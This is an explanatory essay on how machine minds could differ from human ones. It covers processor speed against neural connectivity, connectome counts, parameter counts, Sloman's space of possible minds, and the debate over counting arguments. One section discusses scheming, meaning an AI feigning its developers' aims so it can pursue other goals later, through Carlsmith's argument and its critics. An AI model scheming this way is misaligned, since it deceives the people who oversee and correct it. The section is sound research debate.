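# How Different Machine Minds Could Be from Human Ones: Speed, Connectivity and the Range of Possible Minds

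## What the claim says, and how brains and computers differ

The space of possible minds is the set of all systems, natural or artificial, that could count as minds. Human minds are one part of it. Writers on artificial intelligence often claim that machine minds could vary far more than human minds do, often with the further claim that machines already run much faster than brains but each of their basic parts connects directly to far fewer others, so a machine could be very fast and still have a simple structure, perhaps no richer than an insect's.

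Neither claim implies the other. The space of possible minds could be wide even if every machine had wiring as dense as a brain's, and a fast machine with sparse wiring might think much as people do. The claims are related because no animal combines great speed with sparse wiring, so a machine that did would be one candidate for a mind outside the human range.

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, makes a strong version of the first claim in *The space of minds*. He describes all animal intelligence as a single point, or at most a little cloud, in a large space of possible minds. He reasons that different pressures shape different minds. Natural selection favoured animals that survived and reproduced, and since failure at almost any task could kill an animal, it favoured general competence. Developers train language models (programs that learn to predict text) to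 imitate human writing, then to earn rewards on sets of problems, and increasingly to please their users. Karpathy qualifies his claim by adding that these models remain partly rooted in animal intelligence because they learn from human writing.

The range of possible minds also depends on what counts as a mind. The physicist Frank Wilczek (2019), in *Ecology of Intelligence*, a talk for the online magazine Edge, said that intelligence "can take many forms". His natural examples were all kinds of animals and perhaps even the digestive and immune systems, and he mentioned that some people would include thermostats among the artificial ones. If a thermostat counts, the first claim is true but not very interesting; it becomes interesting when applied to systems that can do a good part of what people do. In the discussion after the talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a modest example of the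 variety he expected within ten to twenty years, describing household robots that detect a person's breathing from Wi-Fi signals and see the warm patch on a couch where someone has just been sitting.

### Neurons, networks and processors

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction through which one neuron signals to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or more than a thousand connections per neuron. To send a signal, a neuron releases chemicals into the gap at a synapse, and the receiving neuron picks them up on its branches. Some of these chemicals push the receiving neuron towards activity and others hold it back. If the push is strong enough, the neuron fires, sending a sharp burst of electricity, called a spike, down its long fibre, the axon. The spike triggers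 the release of chemicals at the synapses on the far end. The brain learns largely by strengthening some of these connections and weakening others.

A processor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Its basic parts are transistors, tiny electrical switches.

An artificial neural network is a program that runs on such chips. It consists of simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight that represents the link's importance, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. Training sets the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are weights. The perceptron, which the US Navy unveiled in 1958, is a very simple example. It read a row of holes in a punched card, predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right, and changed its weights depending on whether the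 prediction was correct.

People often compare a parameter with a synapse because both set how strongly one unit affects another, but the likeness is loose. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern artificial network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. Even a maggot has a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs whose only function is to register how far the animal's body has stretched. It fires faster the further the body stretches, whereas a simple on-off unit could register only that a stretch had occurred.

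Serial work happens one step after another, while parallel work happens in many units at once. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the neurobiologist Liqun Luo illustrates the difference with a tennis player returning a serve. Part of the task is serial, because signals must travel from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord, then to the muscles. But at each stage many neurons work in parallel. Circuits in the retina, for example, extract the ball's position, direction and speed within two or three synapses. The whole return takes a few hundred milliseconds, and the fastest synaptic transmission takes about one millisecond, so the brain has time for at most a few hundred synaptic steps in a row. It can complete the task in so few steps because many cells work at each one.

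Dense connections also compensate for unreliable parts. Luo estimates that a single neuron is precise to about 1 part in 100, compared with 1 in 4.2 billion for a 32-bit number in a computer. But if a neuron averages *n* independent inputs that carry the same information, the noise falls by a factor of √*n*. With 100 inputs, an error of 0.01 falls to 0.001. A serial computer benefits less from such averaging and depends more on accurate parts, because an error at one step carries into all the later ones.

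### Wilczek's comparison

Such comparisons are nearly as old as the electronic computer. Luo traces them to *The Computer and the Brain*, by the mathematician John von Neumann, who pioneered the design that most computers still follow. According to MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, the book began as lectures that Yale invited von Neumann to give in the spring of 1956. He was too ill to give them, and his unfinished manuscript came out in May 1958, after his death.

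Wilczek's July 2019 talk is the clearest short statement of the contrast. He began his list of machines' advantages with speed, saying that a transistor performs 10 billion operations a second, whereas a person watching a film stops seeing separate still pictures at about 40 a second. He added that machines make fewer errors and correct them better, can load enormous amounts of information directly, need little care, and do not die. Because engineers know how they built a machine, they can also add parts to it, such as a new program, an ultraviolet camera, or perhaps one day a quantum processor.

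Wilczek found it almost paradoxical that machines were not doing better despite these advantages. He explained this by pointing to the strengths of brains. Brains repair themselves, and they are compact and use all three dimensions, while chips are nearly flat. Human eyes, ears and muscles also fit the world because evolution shaped them over many millions of years. He thought that engineers could see a way forward on each of these points, and that human senses fall well short of what physics allows.

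Wilczek saw no such way forward on how the basic units connect and multiply. Semiconductor technology, he said, has perhaps a hundred connections per unit, while the brain has thousands. Neurons also come from cells that copy themselves, so their number grows exponentially, and engineering has no comparable way to make units that sophisticated. He considered these gaps large enough to be differences in kind.

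From this he concluded that machines were not about to outstrip human intelligence, "because the engineering substrate just isn’t there". He also rejected talk of an imminent singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had used that word to mean the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and progress runs beyond human control. Vinge had written that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Wilczek, speaking more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, predicted that "that crossover, fortunately, will take decades, if not centuries". When the physicist Seth Lloyd asked whether his main point was that this would happen, only slowly, Wilczek answered yes, which suggests that his forecast was not only about quantum computing, which he had mentioned just before it.

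Wilczek's disagreement with Vinge was about timing. He holds that the mind is a product of matter and that physicists know the relevant laws well enough, so an engineered system could in principle do anything a person can. He attributes the delay to machines' shortage of connections, but this step needs more support than he gave it. By his figures, machines lead brains by a factor of hundreds of millions in speed and trail them by a factor of tens in connections. If extra speed could make up for missing connections at anything like an even rate, machines would have been far ahead in 2019. His conclusion therefore requires that connections matter vastly more than speed. The closest he comes to giving a reason in the talk is his account of learning, in which a child starts with a huge stock of connections and experience reinforces some and removes others. That may explain why brains need so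 many connections, but it does not settle whether a machine that learns in another way needs them too.

### Speeds and connections of unlike things

Wilczek's speed comparison uses figures for two different kinds of thing, which affects every argument that relies on it. His figure for machines, 10 billion a second, is the rate of one transistor, the smallest working part of a machine. His figure for humans, 40 a second, is the rate of a whole person's perception, at the end of a long chain of neurons. The matching figure for a machine would be the number of pictures a second that a complete vision system can tell apart, and any such system works far more slowly than its transistors switch. Less seriously, Wilczek put the machines' lead at a factor of a billion or more, though 10 billion divided by 40 is 250 million.

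Luo's comparison in Nautilus comes closer to comparing individual components. A neuron fires at most about 1,000 times a second, while a personal computer performs about 10 billion elementary operations per second, such as additions. By this measure the computer is 10 million times faster, which is one twenty-fifth of the lead implied by Wilczek's figures. The operations still differ, since one addition takes the work of many transistors and a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires once.

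Counting operations that happen in parallel reverses the result. Edge's *Communal Intelligence*, a talk that responds to Wilczek's and agrees that no singularity is near, multiplies 10^15 synapses by 100 signals a second to get 10^17 operations a second for the whole brain. That is 10 million times the rate of Luo's personal computer. (With the 100 trillion, or 10^14, connections that Quanta Magazine reports, the brain would lead by a factor of one million.) Both results can be correct, because the first counts how quickly steps follow one another and the second counts everything that happens at once. People who call machines faster than brains usually mean the first, so "speed" here means the number of steps a system takes one after another in a second.

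Connectivity means how many other units each basic unit links to directly, and how many links the whole system has. The number depends on what one counts. Wilczek gave semiconductors perhaps a hundred connections per unit. Luo counts three for a transistor, against about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs for an average mammalian neuron. Both counted physical wiring, whereas the links of an artificial neural network exist only as numbers in a calculation. *Comparing Minds and Machines*, an article in a student neuroscience journal, points out that each unit in most such networks links to every unit in the neighbouring layers. A neuron reaches only a small fraction of the other neurons in its brain. But in a network with 10,000 units per layer, each unit would receive 10,000 links from the layer before it, more than Luo's average neuron has. So chips do have sparser connections than brains, but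 for the networks that run on them, the claim has to refer to the total number of links or to how much each unit can do.

The difference between serial computers and parallel brains has also narrowed. Wilczek (2015), in *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted the brain's many noisy units, which fire together, with most computers, which perform one operation at a time, but added that this distinction was already blurring. Artificial networks grew to dozens and then hundreds of layers only in the 2010s, when computer scientists learned to run many of the calculations in parallel.

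### An insect's wiring at a machine's speed

A bee has about a million neurons and a person has 86 billion, roughly 86,000 times as many. If an engineer copied the bee's brain in hardware and ran it 10 million times faster, the speed advantage Luo gives computers over neurons, the copy would go through almost four months of a bee's mental activity each second. It would perform more than a hundred times as many neuron-steps per second as a human brain at its normal pace, but its wiring would still be a bee's.

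Vinge called a mind that differs from a human one only in running faster "weak superhumanity", and something beyond that "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog, and evidently doubted that it would.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a half-joking message to an internet mailing list, argued that dogs could match the output of a human genius. In his scheme, a trainer teaches twenty poodles the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules. Each dog receives its input as coloured lights and gives its output by pushing with a paw. Engineers then copy the dogs' brains into an enormously fast computer and present them with a virtual tape that carries the instructions.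 If a dog gets bored and makes a mistake, the majority outvotes it. The tape could hold a general program for intelligence or a step-by-step simulation of a human genius's brain, and the dogs would eventually produce whatever the genius would have produced.

The two arguments are compatible because the dogs do different jobs in them. Vinge's dog has to reach the insight with its own mind. Bostrom's poodles only serve as a processor and don't need to understand anything, because the intelligence lies in what the tape holds. In his scheme, speed can replace connections only if somebody finds the right program and the memory is large enough for all the intermediate results. A fast machine with simple wiring would not necessarily have either.

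Some abilities may also depend on brain size. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, observes that human-like language is possible with about 100 billion neurons but does not seem possible with the roughly 100 million he attributes to a cat. Comparing two species gives only weak evidence for a threshold, since cats and people differ in many ways besides neuron count. But if such thresholds exist, making a small brain faster would not by itself give it the abilities that require a larger one.

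Whether minds can be ranked at all depends partly on when speed can make up for missing connections. The linear model of intelligence is the assumption that all minds fall on one scale from less to more intelligent. Fast machines with few connections fit this model as long as a given amount of speed always makes up for the same number of missing connections. If that number varies from task to task, one machine could surpass every person at some problems and fail at others that a bee solves, so it would have no single place on the scale.

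## Arguments about how many kinds of mind are possible

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984) by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote, as quoted in Philip Ball's *The Book of Minds* (2022). Sloman saw little use in drawing a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. He expected the space to have many sharp breaks, rather than form a smooth range or divide into two groups. He proposed surveying what different systems can do, then explaining their abilities by their designs. He described these designs as virtual machines, meaning machines made of running software, which one can describe without mentioning the chip or tissue underneath.

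In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) lists fifteen divisions that Sloman drew. Some concern how a system works: whether it changes continuously or in discrete steps, whether it runs in series or in parallel, how complex its stored instructions are, and whether anyone can reprogram it. Others concern its surroundings, such as whether it moves about and whether it can model other minds. Several concern motives, such as whether the system can put off a goal, revise a plan, or have motives about its own motives. The list also includes logical inference and self-awareness.

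Fourteen of the fifteen divisions are two-way choices. If these were independent, they would allow 2^14, or 16,384, combinations. The real number is smaller because a system needs motives before it can have motives about them. The contrast between fast serial computers and densely wired brains falls mainly under one or two of the divisions, so a machine could differ from a brain on those and match it on most of the others.

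Sloman also thought that people could understand how the space of possible minds is ordered. In his 2002 slides *Can We Design a Mind*, he rejected the view that evolved minds are tangles of mechanisms that merely happen to work. In a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, he asked researchers to study niches, the sets of requirements that minds have to meet, as well as designs. Niches matter for any forecast because no one can tell from a list of possible designs alone which of them will meet the requirements that evolution or an engineer imposes.

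### Reasons to think the range is wide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the size of the space of possible minds as a warning in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He argues that humans form a natural class, a group one can generalise about, because they all share one brain architecture. Evolution tends to preserve a common design because once many genes depend on another gene, a change in that gene usually breaks whatever depends on it. Animals, plants and bacteria still use essentially the same ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine, after two billion years. Sexual reproduction also limits how much members of a species differ.

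The term "artificial intelligence" covers designs with no such common inheritance. Yudkowsky writes that two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He draws humans as a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. Around the dot is a region of enhanced minds that people would still recognise as people, then a wider region for whatever those might grow into, and then all other minds. The whole map sits within a larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection, a process that produces complex designs without being a mind.

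Yudkowsky's arithmetic concerns minds that a designer could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2^1,000,000,000,000 strings of that size, so a claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. These chances are not independent, and some generalisations hold for every program: no program can work out for every other program whether it will eventually stop. Still, his warning against generalising is sound. Anyone who says that no mind could want or do a certain thing needs a better reason than that people don't. Giving this warning is a more modest aim than predicting what engineers will build.

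Yampolskiy offers a proof that possible minds are infinite in number but countable, meaning that one could in principle put them in a numbered list. If software could accurately simulate any human or animal brain, then every mind corresponds to a program, and every program is a string of zeros and ones that stands for a whole number. To show that the list never ends, he takes a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeats this forever. He gets a second infinite series from a single design by adding a pause of one nanosecond after each step of the program, then two nanoseconds, then three.

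The proof works, given his assumption that one new fact makes a new mind. But it counts minds as different even when few people would call them different in kind. The minds in his second series can all solve the same problems and differ only in speed, so they are all versions of what Vinge called weak superhumanity. We therefore learn very little about how strange minds can be from the fact that there are infinitely many.

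How minds can differ matters more than how many kinds there are. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, a 2018 talk for Edge, Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London and DeepMind, asks how consciousness is distributed through Sloman's space. He tends to think that human-level intelligence does not require consciousness. He also divides consciousness into aspects that occur together in people but might occur separately in a machine, which could, for example, understand its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer. If he is right, a machine's likeness to humans and its consciousness can vary separately. A machine could talk and plan much as a person does with few of these aspects, or have several of them and behave unlike anything familiar. Shanahan meant this as a possibility in principle, and in 2018 he thought AI was still a long way from raising the question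 in practice.

Karpathy's essay of November 2025 comes closest to explaining why the minds that people actually build should differ from animal minds. He says they differ in material, learning algorithm, daily operation and the pressures that shape them. An animal learns continuously in one body, whereas a language model starts each time from fixed parameters, processes its text and stops. He considers the pressures most important because they determine where development leads in the long run. Animals that live in groups, for instance, devote a lot of brainpower to allies, rivals and mates. Language models, which he describes as humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, develop under what he calls commercial evolution, in which miscounting the letters in "strawberry" does not eliminate a model.

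Karpathy's argument is about a few actual training methods and doesn't depend on how many programs there are, so evidence about those methods can support or weaken it. His own point that the models learn mostly from human writing partly weakens it.

### How the weighting changes the count

A vast number of possible minds are unlike ours, but this shows only that such minds could exist. Concluding that the next mind built will be unlike ours also requires knowing how likely engineers are to build each kind. A toy calculation with program lengths shows how much the conclusion depends on those likelihoods.

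If every string of up to *L* bits counts as a program and all programs get the same weight, those no longer than *h* bits make up a share of roughly 2^−(*L*−*h*), because there are 2^(*h*+1) − 2 of them out of 2^(*L*+1) − 2. If, for the sake of argument, every human-like mind fits into *h* bits, the human-like share is at most that large, so it shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Anyone can make it as small as they like by choosing a larger *L*, without learning anything new about minds.

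Another method is to weight each program by 2^−length, using a prefix-free code, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. A program's weight is then the probability of getting it by tossing a fair coin for each bit until the tosses spell out a complete program. A particular 10-bit program has a weight of 2^−10, or 1/1,024. The weights of all programs in such a code add up to at most 1, so this program keeps at least 1/1,024 of the total, however many longer programs exist.

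| Longest program allowed | Equal weights: share of all programs with 10 bits or fewer | Weight 2^−length: share of one 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 in 1,024 |
| 40 bits | about 1 in a billion | at least 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 bits | about 1 in 10^27 | at least 1 in 1,024 |

Counting equally gives the same result as weighting by length if one counts strings of bits instead of programs. A computer might read bits until it has a complete program and ignore the rest. Of all strings *L* bits long, 2^(*L*−10) then begin with a given 10-bit program, because the remaining bits can be anything. That is a share of 2^−10 for every *L* of at least 10. A shorter program leaves more bits free, so it appears in more strings. The answer therefore depends on whether one counts different programs or the different ways of writing each program down.

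Weighting by length is not neutral either. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so the choice of language affects which minds get most of the weight.

Real AI developers use neither method. They choose a network design, a body of data and a set of rewards, and a training procedure then changes the parameters a little at a time. The training method and the data determine how probable each program is, making some likely and leaving nearly all the rest with practically no chance.

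### Are most possible minds more intelligent than people?

In *Artificial Fun* (2016), Soenke Ziesche and Yampolskiy conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones. They treat the space of minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms, and base this conclusion on the limited number of these that human minds can perform. They credit the idea to a 2012 paper by Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who likened it to the discovery that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe.

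If human minds are finite in number and possible minds are infinite, then nearly all possible minds are not human. It doesn't follow that most are cleverer than humans, because a mind can also differ from human minds by being duller or by being good at other things. The same reasoning applied to bees would show that most possible minds are not bee minds, but not that most are cleverer than bees.

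"Majority" also has no fixed meaning in an infinite list. In the usual order, even and odd numbers alternate, so half of the whole numbers seem to be even. If the list instead repeats a pattern of two odd numbers and then one even number, it still contains every whole number, but only about a third of the entries up to any late point are even. Yampolskiy's own constructions raise the same problem for minds. Giving copies of a program about as clever as a bee different favourite numbers produces an infinite family of minds less intelligent than people. Doing the same with a program far cleverer than any person produces another infinite family. Either family can be the majority, depending on the order of the list.

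Ordering the list by program length would determine the proportions, but length does not measure intelligence. A long program may consist mostly of stored facts. A very short one could solve extremely hard problems by trying every possible answer if it had unlimited computing power, as Yampolskiy notes of minds with infinite resources. Weighting by length would give short programs much of the total, and nobody knows how intelligent they would be on real hardware.

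Yampolskiy's narrower claim is that since a human mind has a finite number of possible states, some minds have far more states than a person could ever fully represent. This claim needs no weighting of possible minds because it says only that such minds exist. The conclusion about the majority of minds does need a weighting, which Ziesche and Yampolskiy did not give. That conclusion also assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, which critics of the linear model dispute.

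### The minds that training can reach

*My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), by the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope, makes the best case that the systems people build will come from a small part of the space of possible minds. Pope was answering a podcast in which Yudkowsky pictured that space as a giant sphere with all humans in one tiny corner, and compared humans to cars of the same make and model in different colours.

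Pope replies that the sphere is the wrong picture. Data with many dimensions almost always cluster on thin surfaces and leave most of the available space empty. For example, nearly every possible arrangement of coloured dots looks like static, and only a minute fraction look like pictures of real things. Pope expects the same of minds, so he thinks the size of the whole space is no guide to the distance between two minds that training could produce.

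Pope gives several reasons to expect the reachable set to be small. He lists eleven of the many ways researchers have tried to make machines learn, including networks that edit their own parameters, simulated evolution of network designs, and learning rules modelled on biological neurons. Most did not work very well. The most successful approach combines a lot of prediction with a smaller amount of learning from reward, and Pope thinks the brain does much the same. Most of the engineers were not trying to copy the brain, so he takes this similarity as a sign that few good methods exist.

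The available data narrow the set further. Developers train powerful models mostly on human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Pope thinks data matter more than network design, because a design developed for language also handles images, sound and games with few changes. He concludes that future AI systems will be more like people than the size of the space of possible minds suggests, and will differ from one another mainly because of their training data. As support, he cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier with almost 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

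This last result only weakly supports a claim about minds. It concerns one type of classifier, and small variation within one training set-up does not show how much two different set-ups differ. The poor results of most of the eleven alternatives are better evidence, though they cover only what people had tried by early 2023.

A defender of Yudkowsky can also accept Pope's picture and keep most of the original claim. Suppose the reachable minds vary along 40 dimensions and people differ from one another along only three of them. The set of reachable minds is then tiny compared with a space of 30 million dimensions, but people still occupy a small part of it. To show that AI systems will be human-like, Pope needs the stronger claim that training on human data moves them towards that part. This is plausible for models that mainly imitate text, but less so as developers rely more on other training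 signals. Karpathy, writing two and a half years later, described models that increasingly learn from rewards on problem sets and from users' approval.

The dispute continued after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies instead of evidence.

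### Counting and overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) dispute the inference from "more numerous" to "more likely". They respond to an argument about scheming, where an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue others later. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had reasoned in a report that a schemer could have almost any goal, while a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs fairly specific ones. He argued that there are therefore "more" possible schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. The argument that AI will be alien because alien minds outnumber human-like ones has the same form.

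Belrose and Pope answer with a parody. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. A network must compute a fairly specific function to succeed on new examples, while an overfitted network can behave in any way on them. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce overfitting.

One example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible functions from questions to answers. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 correctly answer all 992 questions in the training set. A function picked at random from that group would answer about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining questions correctly, but the real network learned to add numbers it had not seen.

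Belrose and Pope also consider whether networks are unable to represent the bad functions. They cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training set but no better than chance on other examples, and their parameter settings were often close to those of good networks. So networks can represent the bad functions, and ordinary training avoids them even though many lie close to good ones.

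They blame the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The rule gives contradictory answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. A die has six faces, so the rule gives each a one in six chance. But if one applies the rule to every angle at which the die could come to rest, the die should often end up balanced on a corner.

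The addition example shows that training doesn't pick at random among the functions that fit the data, so we can't infer what a network will learn from the number of those functions alone. But the example doesn't show that trained networks think like people. A network can add correctly by a method no person uses, and a system can generalise well while pursuing goals its developers never intended.

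### Replies to the critique

Some defenders answer that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Alex Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, reports a reply from Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. Hubinger agrees that nobody should count functions, but says his own arguments counted parameter settings or weighted programs by length. This is the same distinction as between programs and strings in the toy calculation. Many settings can produce the same function, and if a simple function leaves more parameters free, more settings produce it. More settings could then produce the network that adds correctly than the one that memorises.

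Turner, who sides with the critics, grants that parameter settings are a better thing to count, and mentions some evidence that a function's share of parameter space approximates how often training finds it. But he points out that nobody can yet measure what share of that space leads to scheming, and that Hubinger concedes the space is too poorly understood to do so. Turner thinks weighting programs by length is even less relevant, since neural networks do not learn by drawing bit strings. The reply therefore makes the form of the argument defensible but does not supply the measurements it needs. Nobody has measured what share of parameter space leads to human-like minds either.

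A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry, to make the dependence on sampling clearer. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line between two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the line.

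In the discussion below the post, a defender accepted that the true sampling method is unknown but argued that almost any method would make friendly goals rare, unless someone built very specific information into it. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Yet evolution produced legs quite readily because selection favoured them.

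The blogger segyges argues in *counting arguments and ai* that calculations shouldn't treat every protein or body part as an independent accident, because evolution modifies what it already has. For example, hands and feet have much the same bones, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. For AI, the specific information that the defender asked for may already be in the human text that models learn from, though how much of that information is relevant to goals is a separate question.

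The 2026 post argues that counting should still carry some weight when little else is known, though less the further the count strays from how developers train real systems. Carlsmith takes a similar line in his reply to Belrose and Pope. He imagines a man who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, a Chinese restaurant is a good guess. Learning that the man chose golf over the city's many cinemas should not change that guess much. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks the fact that networks do not overfit shows that one count failed, but not what training tends to produce in other respects.

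He adds that direct evidence about those preferences would soon outweigh any count, for example if the man turned out to hate Chinese food. He asks Belrose and Pope to name the property that training favours and show that schemers lack it. "Simplicity" is not enough, because a schemer's goal might be simple too. Pope's case for human-like machines needs similar support. A network that learns to continue human text could do so by forming something like the human concepts behind it, or it could reach the same words by some other route. Finding out which requires comparing what goes on inside networks and brains.

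## Measurements of connections and speeds in brains and machines

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Biologists have finished connectomes only for small animals. They have to estimate the numbers of neurons and synapses in a mouse or a person from samples, so the human figures, which people use most often in comparisons with machines, are among the least certain.

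### Neurons and synapses in five animals

John White and colleagues (1986) published the first connectome in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. This roundworm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. The team photographed thin slices of the worm under an electron microscope and traced each cell by hand from one picture to the next. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of an adult fruit fly in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*. Software traced the cells and detected the synapses, and people corrected the tracing. Such software misses some synapses and marks others that aren't there, so the count of neurons is more reliable than the count of synapses.

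Nobody can trace 86 billion cells in this way. Frederico Azevedo and colleagues (2009), in *Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells*, dissolved brain tissue into a liquid full of cell nuclei, mixed it evenly, and counted the neurons' nuclei in small samples. They found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men, with a standard deviation of about 8 billion. Researchers estimate the number of synapses in the human brain by counting them in tiny pieces of tissue and scaling up. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, uses a range of 180 to 320 trillion.

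| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about 7,000, some of them onto muscles | about 23 | complete map |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | about 50 million | about 360 | complete map of one brain |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no complete count | unknown | estimate from samples |
| Mouse | 70 to 100 million | no complete count | thousands for many cells in the cortex | estimate from samples |
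| Human | about 86 billion | 180 to 320 trillion | about 2,100 to 3,700 | estimates from samples |

A person has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly but only six to ten times as many synapses per neuron, so most of the difference in total synapses comes from the number of neurons. The human synapse figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and Quanta Magazine's round figure of 100 trillion is well below the range in the table.

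Very few human neurons also have close to the average number of synapses. About 70 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Most of those are tiny granule cells with around five inputs each. The cerebellum also contains some 15 million Purkinje cells, which have between 10,000 and 100,000 synapses each. A minority of the brain's neurons must therefore have nearly all its synapses.

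Counting synapses also overstates how many cells a neuron reaches, because two neurons often share several synapses. Albert Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Network statistics of the whole-brain connectome of Drosophila*, ignored pairs of fly neurons with fewer than five synapses between them. The average neuron then sent signals to about 20 others, so measuring connectivity by partners instead of synapses gives a much lower figure than 360.

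### Parameters and synapses

Developers know exactly how many parameters their models have, though many companies keep the number secret. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. These are some published sizes.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion |
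| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion |

If one parameter equalled one synapse, Mistral Large 4 would have about 21,000 times as many connections as a fruit fly, and a person would have 170 to 305 times as many as the model. By this count, large language models are far above insect scale (the number of neurons and synapses in an insect's brain). A fast machine with insect-scale wiring is possible, but these models are not examples of one unless a parameter does much less than a synapse.

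A parameter may do less than a synapse, because it normally stays fixed once training ends, while a synapse can change over several timescales as the brain works. But it may also do more, because it can hold a more precise number, while a synapse is noisy and can probably store only a few bits.

The comparison is harder still when a network reuses its weights. Each synapse serves a single link, but many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter to every part of a picture. A filter three pixels wide and three high has nine weights. Applied at each position in an image of a million pixels, those nine weights define about nine million links. A network can therefore have many more links than its parameter count suggests.

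### How much one neuron does

Biological neurons and artificial units differ even more than their connections do. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, neuroscientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested how large a network of artificial units has to be to imitate one biological neuron. According to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021), they used other neuroscientists' equations for how neurons behave to calculate the response to thousands of random inputs. They then trained artificial networks to produce the same responses.

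The simplest kind of model neuron, called integrate-and-fire, adds the inputs that excite it, subtracts those that inhibit it, and fires if the result passes a threshold. A network with one hidden layer of a single unit could imitate it. Imitating a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, a large neuron with long branches, took seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units. The often-quoted figure of five to eight layers for a neuron comes from this result.

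The difficulty comes partly from the dendrites, the branches that receive the signals. The cell combines inputs over tens of milliseconds, and its response depends on where and when each one arrives. Beniaguev and colleagues also removed NMDA receptors from the equations. These receptors make the combined effect of neighbouring inputs differ from the sum of their separate effects. Without them, a network with one hidden layer was enough to reproduce the cell's response.

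The experiment is good evidence that treating a cortical neuron as a single artificial unit leaves out a lot. It doesn't show that the brain is equivalent to an artificial network with 896 units for each of its neurons, because the researchers imitated a set of equations for only one type of cell. Most human neurons are granule cells, which are much simpler, and a real neuron may also do things that the equations omit.

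Another problem with measuring a component's contribution by how many units it takes to imitate it is that brains and computers can each need many units to imitate one part of the other. If neurons could match the precision of a 32-bit number only by averaging independent copies of a signal, they would need about 1.8 × 10^15 copies on Luo's figures, which is some 20,000 times as many neurons as a person has. This would not show that one number in a computer does more than a brain. It is more useful to ask how many artificial units it takes to do a neuron's job in a working system, which may not require copying the neuron's every response.

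### Clocks, nerves and wires

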